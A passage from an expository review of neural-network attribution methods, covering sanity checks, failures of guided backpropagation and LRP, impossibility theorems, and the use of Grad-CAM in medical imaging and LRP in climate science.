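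The second test used a new network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). To compare two maps, they used three measures:

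- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. They computed it both with signs and with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges in each map.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps of a junco, a small bird, hardly changed as more of the network's weights were randomized. When the network had been trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence.

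Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that part of this result came from a bug, which had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. Guided backpropagation still failed in their own experiment, where randomizing the last layer left the map unchanged.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird's outline stayed visible after several steps, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps, so people can't tell by eye whether a map depends on the network.

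### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had noticed that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map of a tabby cat whichever class they asked about. The plain gradient gave very different ones. They explained this with a network that has one layer of random filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and random weights $v_i$ leading to the class score. For a small patch $y$ of the image, the two methods compute, up to scale,

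$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\,w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w_i, \qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \sum_{i:\,w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i.$$

Both sums include only the filters that the patch activated. In the gradient, the weight $v_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. Each remaining filter points partly in the direction of the patch, and the rest of it is random and averages out, so the sum resembles the patch. All the patches together resemble the image. The class affects only which filters enter the sum, which makes little difference when there are many of them. For filters covering 3 by 3 color pixels, on the order of a thousand are enough to recover a patch with an error below 0.1.

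Deconvolution behaves the same way if the network has max-pooling but produces noise otherwise, which agrees with the earlier finding that it needs max-pooling to produce recognizable pictures. The proof extends to deeper networks, but it assumes random weights, so for trained networks the claim depends more on experiments.

### Why some LRP maps are the same for every class

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in several LRP rules. With alpha = 1 and beta = 0, the alpha-beta rule passes on only positive shares of relevance, and repeated sharing evens out the differences between classes. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. For two classes that start from different units, the relevance becomes:

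| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in scale, and normalizing the map for display removes that difference. In the VGG-16 image network, the rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

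The team tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images each. Deep Taylor decomposition also converged to a single pattern, as did the common alpha-beta setting (2, 1), although that setting passes on negative relevance. Larger alpha and beta values converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps. LRP's basic rule, which equals gradient times input, did not converge, as expected. DeepLIFT didn't either, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the team removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

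The composite recipe that many LRP users had adopted only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but couldn't change the details within a region. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed it because standard test photographs usually contain one object. They also think it may matter less in applications such as Böhle's Alzheimer's scans, where local features of the tissue may be enough to predict the disease.

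### Replies to the randomization test

In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo and colleagues reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained networks. The first reply came from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients. In a note on the paper that year, they argued that their method passes the test if the attributions keep their signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore reported results both with and without signs.

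In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld objected to the task used in earlier sanity checks. They built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps for a random network looked clearly different from those for the trained one. Guided backpropagation can therefore pass or fail the check depending on the data.

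The most detailed criticism of the randomization test came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared it with a version of the pixel-removal test that replaces the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better in the removal test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation ranked below all three in the randomization test.

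They traced part of the conflict to SSIM, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A useless method that outputs random numbers would come out on top, and the plain gradient may owe some of its good score to its noise.

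The other problem is that the network keeps some of its behavior when its upper layers are randomized. If a patch of grass has no effect on the output of the intact lower layers, it can't affect the network's final output either, so a faithful map should show nothing there before or after randomization. In ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carried much of the signal past the randomized weights, and the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. Strongly active regions also tend to remain influential. If one region's activations are ten times as large as those of another region of the same size, and the stronger region contributes positively to a unit with random weights, the paper's formula gives the weaker region only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

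Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that do. Several of them had invented LRP, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. Their argument doesn't apply to the finding about cats and spaniels, because in that case the network was intact and only the class changed. The pixel-removal test also has a weakness, because a map that just traces conspicuous objects will often cover the pixels whose removal lowers the score.

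Hooker and colleagues ran a third kind of test, whose results matched neither of the other two. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and then retrained the network so that it could adapt to damaged images. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on this test than a random ranking. Researchers also still disagree about how to explain the unchanging maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information used in a decision and aren't scores for the inputs.

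### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested attributions by changing how the input was recorded. They trained a network on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every picture, so the researchers argued that their attributions should be the same too.

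The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, because they depend on the weights and on which units are active, and neither changed. Gradient times input and LRP failed. Suppose the lamp's controls run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. The settings (0.3, 0.2) become (−0.7, −0.8), and the brightness is still 0.5. The gradient is still (1, 1), but gradient times input changes from (0.3, 0.2) to (−0.7, −0.8), as if both controls darkened the lamp.

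Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros, which represent white after the shift. When the team added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

Users can avoid the failures of integrated gradients by shifting the baseline along with the data. The difference between input and baseline then stays the same, and so do the attributions. A baseline should therefore represent a definite state of the world, such as a lamp that is off, and not just the number zero. Guided backpropagation succeeds on this test but can ignore the last layer of the network, so passing a single test establishes little.

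### Watermarks that carry no information

The best-known case of an attribution method exposing a fault is the photographer's tag on horse pictures in the Clever Hans study. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods would highlight such a mark even if it carried no information. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version it was on half of each, and the third version had no watermark.

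They trained convolutional networks on each version. The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly confounded test images but fell to 0.79 on balanced ones, while networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on both.

The team then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever data the network had trained on. The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained, for networks trained on confounded or balanced data. Gradient SHAP is a sampling version of expected gradients. The last two rows use no network.

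| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | 0% |

Attributions to the watermark were highest for networks trained without it. The team also reversed the color code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule then gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it, although the images looked the same as before and the networks were about as accurate. Kindermans and colleagues had found the same weakness in gradient times input, which the epsilon rule closely resembles. In a second experiment, with images of animals and vehicles, brightening an image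 raised the importance of its lightness for every method except deconvolution, regardless of how the network was trained.

Clark and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the attributions are largely independent of the model. They used absolute values, which discard the signs that changed first when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. A network trained on balanced data may also have to process the watermark to detect the animal behind it, so a high attribution there could be faithful even though the watermark is unrelated to the class. They also did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. But they are right to warn that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the network learned to rely on it, which is why the edited pictures in the Clever Hans study mattered.

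### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions about a model can't be answered from certain attributions at all. They considered a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount, for example whether it would rise or fall. The theorem has four conditions:

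- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- **The baseline reaches outside the neighborhood.** The feature varies continuously around its present value, and at least some of the baseline or background data lies beyond the range of changes the user asks about.
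- **The class of models is rich enough.** It must contain models that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the input, and follow simple piecewise linear functions farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't.
- **The user relies on the attribution alone,** and wants a rule that works for every model in the class.

Under these conditions, the rates at which any such rule correctly detects each of the two behaviors add up to at most 1, which is the total from flipping a coin.

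A complete attribution method can give the same result for two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose the models have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 5. The first model outputs $2x$. The second model's output rises by 3 per unit up to $x = 4$ and then falls by 2 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 10 at the input. A complete method's attributions must sum to this difference, so it gives the feature +10 in both cases. Yet a small increase from 5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof also adjusts the model far from the input, until the attribution has any desired value.

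The plain gradient can be used to answer the question in this example, because it depends only on how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always detects sensitivity to small enough changes, though it can fail for larger ones.

The team also ran experiments to see how often the problem arises in networks that people train, since a worst-case theorem doesn't show this. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose and how much it moved. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

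Neither SHAP nor integrated gradients was designed to predict how changing an input affects the output, so these results don't show that either method divides up a prediction wrongly. But people do use the numbers to predict such effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. In their example, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to any of ten features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply.

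*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that no features are left unranked, and does not refer to the sum of the attributions. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and retraining produces equally accurate models that rely on one or the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change between them, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about some of the models or leave the two features unranked.

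### Disagreement between methods

Users run into these problems when two methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

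The team turned these criteria into six measures and compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP when they scored regions instead of pixels. Agreement was higher on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, partly because it has only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three.

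Much of the disagreement between methods on tabular data arises because some measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which also measures contribution, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. That may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since guided backpropagation and deconvolution can agree because both redraw the input image.

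In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants thought the two explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7%. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date, how well the explanation fitted their intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

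### Effects on practice

People who develop attribution methods have adopted the randomization test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) use it to check new methods. Wang and colleagues describe both of Adebayo's tests in their review, and Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation's failure among known faults.

There is less sign of an effect on people who apply the methods. Fourteen participants in the online study said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them by personal rules of thumb, such as ease of use or good documentation, and five had no way to settle them. Four years after the randomization tests, only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do appears to come from these 14 people, so it is very uncertain.

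The impossibility theorem doesn't seem to have put people off SHAP either. The theorem appeared in 2022, and monthly downloads of the Python package were still rising between 2025 and 2026. Download counts don't measure whether users became more careful about the questions they used SHAP to answer.

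## Medical imaging and Grad-CAM

Most researchers who explain medical imaging networks use Grad-CAM, and they continued to prefer it after integrated gradients and SHAP appeared in 2017. The field therefore didn't follow the usual sequence from gradients to integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values. Grad-CAM computes gradients back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels, so its heatmaps show smooth regions with little detail.

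### How Grad-CAM computes its map

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. In the last convolutional layer the patterns are complex, but each grid still has the layout of the image. Grad-CAM uses these grids as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of the last convolutional layer.
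2. Choose a class $c$ and compute the gradient of its score $y^c$ with respect to every value in every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and draw it as a heatmap.

For feature maps with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, steps 3 to 5 are

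$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u=1}^{H}\sum_{v=1}^{W}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each 2 by 2, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\0.5&-1.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

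The heatmap marks the left side of the image, most strongly at the top. The right side lowered the class score, but after the ReLU it looks the same as an area that had no effect.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because networks reduce the resolution of an image in their later layers. If a network halves the resolution of a 224 by 224 image five times, its last feature maps are 7 by 7, and each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid blends neighboring values, which makes the regions look smooth. The maps also have little of the speckle seen in gradient saliency maps, because the gradient passes only through the layers above the last convolutional one, and averaging it over each feature map removes much of its variation.

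Grad-CAM generalizes an earlier method called class activation mapping (CAM). Farahani, Fiok and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI*, describe CAM as relying on a layer that averages each feature map, for which its inventors removed the network's fully connected layers. In a network that ends this way, the class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the averages:

$$y^c = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}.$$

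The gradient is then $w_k/(HW)$ at every position in map $k$, so Grad-CAM's weight for that map is also $w_k/(HW)$. For these networks, Grad-CAM before the ReLU is therefore gradient times input applied to the last feature maps, and the heatmap values add up to $y^c - b$, the score minus its constant term. Saturation is not a problem above that layer because the score is linear in the feature maps. However, step 5 discards the negative values, so the finished heatmap no longer adds up to the score. In networks with more complicated final layers, even the map before the ReLU may not add up to the score.

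### Resolution in three dimensions

Many medical scans are three-dimensional and consist of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. The method is the same, with the average taken over depth as well as height and width. Suppose a scan has 128 voxels per side and the network has four pooling stages, each of which halves the resolution:

$$128 \to 64 \to 32 \to 16 \to 8.$$

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) warn that Grad-CAM can obscure small abnormalities such as the plaques of multiple sclerosis. In their example, the last feature maps have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 values for a scan of about 2.1 million voxels, so each value covers a cube 16 voxels wide. If a voxel is 1 mm wide, the cube has a volume of about 4.1 cm³, and a round lesion 5 mm across would fill less than 2% of it. In one Alzheimer's study that they reviewed, the final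 grid was 6 × 7 × 6, or 252 values for the whole scan.

LRP returns a value for every voxel, so its maps can pick out small regions. Bhati and colleagues note that Eitel and colleagues' 2019 LRP maps for a multiple sclerosis network highlighted individual lesions in the brain's white matter.

Coarse maps may be good enough to check that a network relies on the lungs and not on a text label in the corner, but they can't answer finer questions. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* presents Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases as evidence that a network's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features. In the same passage, the paper acknowledges that the maps are too coarse to distinguish benign from malignant nodules, and it leaves integrated gradients to future work.

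### Counts from published reviews

Four reviews from 2026 show how often researchers used each method. Bhati and colleagues searched for studies of 3D medical images published between January 2018 and May 2026 and kept 32. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis) covers about 409 studies of the brain from 2017 to 2025. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues) found 127 studies that classified photographs of the mouth, 47 of which used an explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues) found explanations in 40 of 213 studies. It lists 15 of those 40 but names the method for only seven.

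| Review | Studies | Grad-CAM and relatives | LRP | Integrated gradients or plain gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (brain imaging) | About 409 | 160 | 58 | 35 and 18 | 52 |
| Bhati and colleagues (3D scans) | 32 | 21 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Goodmaker and colleagues (oral cancer) | 47 with explanations | 31 | None listed | 3 | 3 |
| Brak and colleagues (brain tumors) | 7 with a named method | 3 | None listed | None listed | 4 |

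A study that used several methods counts under each of them. Grad-CAM leads clearly in three of the four reviews. The brain-tumor figures are too small to count as an exception, since one more Grad-CAM study would have produced a tie. The other small reviews also have weaknesses. Only one person screened the oral-cancer studies, and Bhati and colleagues did not keep the full search strings needed to repeat their search. More than half of their sample is MRI, so it partly covers the same literature as the neuroimaging survey. Rahman and colleagues' survey is the best evidence of the four because of its size.

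Several of the brain imaging studies that Rahman and colleagues describe applied SHAP to a table of measurements from each scan, such as the thickness of the cortex in different regions, much as others apply it to patient records. SHAP's 52 uses in brain imaging were therefore not necessarily on voxels. One comparison of models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan used both kinds of data. SHAP gave consistent explanations for the model trained on measurements, but Deep SHAP's explanations of a convolutional network varied noticeably with the background data. The correlations between SHAP and Grad-CAM maps were near zero.

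Results differed for EEG, which records brain activity from the scalp. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, searched in November 2021 and found only 33 studies that explained a neural network's output. The plain gradient was the most common method, followed by plots of the network's filters. This sample is also small, and it is five years old.

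### Three phases without a succession

Bhati and colleagues divide the history of 3D imaging into three phases. In the first, from 2018 to 2020, a few studies showed that attribution could work in three dimensions. Respond-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, explained networks for 3D images of cells, while other researchers applied LRP to brain diseases. M3D-CAM, a PyTorch library, made 3D activation maps easier to produce.

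Clinical applications followed from 2021 to 2023, for conditions including Alzheimer's disease, Parkinsonian syndromes and prostate cancer, and Grad-CAM became the dominant method. Since 2024 researchers have tried a wider range of methods, such as LRP with relevance summed over the regions of a brain atlas, and Shapley values that use a generative model to fill in missing parts of a scan. Grad-CAM is still the most common.

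Only the last phase resembles the usual sequence, and only slightly. LRP was present from the start but did not displace Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and SHAP were public before the first study in the review, so people who chose Grad-CAM in 2021 already had both methods available.

### Reasons for choosing Grad-CAM

Rahman and colleagues judge that researchers often chose methods in an "arbitrary or heuristic manner". They note that researchers have recently used CAM-based methods heavily despite their limitations, and have made little use of integrated gradients, which has a stronger theoretical basis. They think post hoc methods are so widely used largely because the software is free, easy to use and rarely has special requirements. Bhati and colleagues likewise attribute Grad-CAM's use to its simple implementation and its compatibility with existing convolutional networks. *Segmentation-Free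 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* gives a similar reason, that users don't have to modify their network.

Reviewers have mostly inferred teams' reasons for choosing Grad-CAM from published papers. A team that doesn't explain its choice may still have had a reason, and there are good reasons to avoid the alternatives. Integrated gradients needs many backward passes through a large 3D network, and it has no obvious baseline scan, since an all-black scan doesn't correspond to a healthy patient. SHAP would have to treat 2 million voxels as separate features or group them into regions, which introduces another choice. Grad-CAM needs one backward pass, no baseline and no propagation rules. It also passed the weight-randomization test, although its ease of use probably persuaded more people.

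The case that researchers chose a method arbitrarily is stronger for guided backpropagation. Rahman and colleagues count 39 brain-imaging studies that used it, more than used integrated gradients, even though its map can stay nearly the same when the network's upper layers are randomized. Some of those studies included it only for comparison.

Brain-imaging researchers had no clearly better method to switch to, either. One study found that integrated gradients captured the effects of Alzheimer's disease better than LRP, while others preferred LRP to gradient methods. A further study compared six methods on a 3D network and favored deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with alpha = 1 and beta = 0, because their maps were focused and agreed with the medical literature, while Grad-CAM's maps looked scattered. But Sixt and colleagues had shown that these LRP rules can give almost the same map for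 every class, so agreement with the literature is weak evidence that a map reflects how the network made its prediction.

### Checking the maps

Only four of the 32 studies in Bhati and colleagues' review measured the quality of their explanations. The rest mostly relied on looking at the maps or comparing them with known anatomy. All four proposed or compared explanation methods, so none of the studies that only applied an existing method to a disease tested it numerically. The tests also measured different things. One study checked whether the maps overlapped with annotated regions, two removed the voxels with the highest attributions, and the Respond-CAM study checked how closely its maps added up to the class score.

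Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' annotations is a more demanding test than checking them by eye. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested whether eight saliency methods, applied to several chest X-ray networks, could locate pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports their conclusion that saliency maps need additional scrutiny before anyone relies on them in such a high-risk field. It also describes a test of seven methods on chest X-rays, in which Grad-CAM did best but the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

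A map may fail to match the annotations because of the network rather than the attribution method, but the comparison is a fair test of whether a doctor can use the map to find the disease. Results on this test are uneven even within one network. In *A Real Time Method for Distinguishing COVID-19 Utilizing 2D-CNN and Transfer Learning*, Grad-CAM located bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis poorly when judged against radiologists' labels.

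Ratings by clinicians tend to look better. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a network that classifies chest X-rays. They gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 and judged that 95% matched the expected location of the abnormality completely or partly. However, all 100 maps came from correctly classified images, and a broad region that only partly overlaps the right area still counts toward the 95%. The clinicians also rated how plausible the maps looked, which doesn't establish whether the maps faithfully show what the network relied on.

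Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal avoided some of these problems by simulating EEG recordings, so they knew which signals distinguished the classes. They tested how well 12 methods identified the signal's timing, frequency and distribution over the scalp. Grad-CAM was among the worst at timing, as expected from its coarse resolution, but among the best at showing the distribution over the scalp. DeepLIFT was the most reliable overall, with LRP and gradient times input close behind.

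The plain gradient, the most popular method in EEG research, often located the signals well. But its maps hardly changed when the team trained the network on shuffled labels, so a plausible map did not prove that the network had learned anything useful. This contradicts Adebayo and colleagues' result for images, where the plain gradient passed the same kind of test. A method that passes on images may therefore need retesting on other kinds of data.

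### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM remains popular even though many researchers now use vision transformers in place of the convolutional networks it was designed for. Vision transformers lack the usual convolutional feature maps. They cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Their layers mix information among all the tokens, so a token in a late layer no longer describes only its own patch. A standard vision transformer also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and which the model uses to make its final prediction.

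Anyone applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer has to choose a layer, which values within it to treat as feature maps, and whether to take the weights from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe six possible places within each layer to take the feature maps from, so a common model with 12 layers allows 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 combinations. On a photograph of a terrier, some choices highlighted the dog and others its surroundings. Weighting by patch tokens in the final layer could leave the map almost blank, because only the class token goes on to the classifier and the patch tokens have no further effect on the score.

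Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, to see how the researchers had justified it:

| Justification or citation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to transformers | 26 |
| A work with a justification, but no statement that the paper used its method | 18 |
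| Only *pytorch-grad-cam*, a software package | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

Most of these papers don't give enough detail to tell exactly which heatmap the researchers computed. The researchers could also have tried several versions and published the most convincing one, even without meaning to mislead. The audit doesn't show how often this happened, or that the published maps were wrong.

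The 175 papers came mainly from computer-vision conferences and the engineering journal *IEEE Access*, so the percentages may not hold for medicine. But medical researchers are adopting transformers too. Goodmaker and colleagues found them in 25 of the 127 oral-cancer studies, mostly from 2024 onward. Grad-CAM was by far the most common explanation method in the same literature.

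## Climate science and layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP entered climate research through a small group at Colorado State University. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff wrote in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) that they knew of no published use of the method in their field. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn called it the most informative visualization method they had tried in *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020), and still knew of no other group using it in meteorology.

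### The first examples

Toms and colleagues began with a task whose answer they already knew, distinguishing El Niño from La Niña. These are the warm and cool phases of a fluctuation in the surface temperature of the tropical Pacific. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of eight units each on monthly maps of temperature anomalies, which are departures from the long-term average. It classified all 168 test maps correctly. LRP put most of the relevance in the tropical Pacific, but in the eastern Pacific for an El Niño in 1998 and in the central Pacific for one in 1987. Climatologists already recognized eastern and central Pacific El Niños as two types.

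The individual maps could vary less than they seem to. At the input, the team used a propagation rule that depends on the network's weights but not on the temperatures. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer therefore always spreads its relevance over the globe in the same pattern, and every map is a mixture of those eight patterns.

Toms and colleagues' second network predicted whether a place on the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than average about two months later, and was right 67% of the time. When they varied the interval, the tropical Pacific was most relevant for forecasts four to six months ahead, and the North Pacific for temperatures at the time of the input map. A linear regression continued to give the tropical Pacific the most weight as the interval changed. The team trusted the network's pattern more, partly because the network was slightly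 more accurate.

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn applied LRP to a network that estimates radar images of storms from satellite data, for places without radar coverage. Its inputs are three infrared channels and a map of lightning. Gradient saliency maps were almost the same for every case, showing that adding lightning nearby would raise the estimate most. LRP gave most weight to lightning where there was some, and otherwise highlighted dense cloud and cloud edges. The team then tested these findings without LRP. A network given each pixel in isolation did much worse, and artificial clouds with very sharp edges produced the strongest radar estimates.

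### Guessing the decade from a temperature map

*Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020) best shows what climate researchers wanted from LRP. In it, Barnes, Toms and colleagues asked which regions of a single year's map reliably reveal forced change, which is change caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases. This is hard because temperatures also vary naturally and climate models disagree with one another.

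The team took one simulation from each of 29 climate models. Each simulation had a map of average temperature, with 4,050 grid points, for every year from 1920 to 2099. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on 23 of the simulations and tested it on the other six. To date a map correctly, the network had to find signs of change that were common to the models and stood out from natural variation.

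In an earlier version, the network had output the year as a single number. Barnes and colleagues changed the task to choosing among 22 decades because they considered LRP suitable only for classification, so the explanation method determined the design of the model. To avoid losing the exact year, they divided each year between neighboring decades. The year 1984, for example, became 0.9 for the decade centered on 1985 and 0.1 for the one centered on 1975, since

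$$0.9 \cdot 1985 + 0.1 \cdot 1975 = 1984.$$

The network dated maps from before about 1960 poorly and later maps increasingly well. It also put real temperature maps from 1956 to 2018 in roughly the right order, although it had been trained only on simulations. The team then averaged the LRP maps for all predictions within two years of the correct year.

Eastern China was relevant from about 1970 to 2020, most strongly around 2000. This is probably because air pollution cooled the region while most of the world warmed, so a cool eastern China indicated those decades. The Southern Ocean gained relevance during the 21st century. The Arctic had little relevance, although it warms faster than anywhere else, because its temperature varies a lot from year to year and differs between models. For the real map of 1997, a year with a strong El Niño, the network hardly used the warm tropical Pacific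 and relied more on the Southern Ocean.

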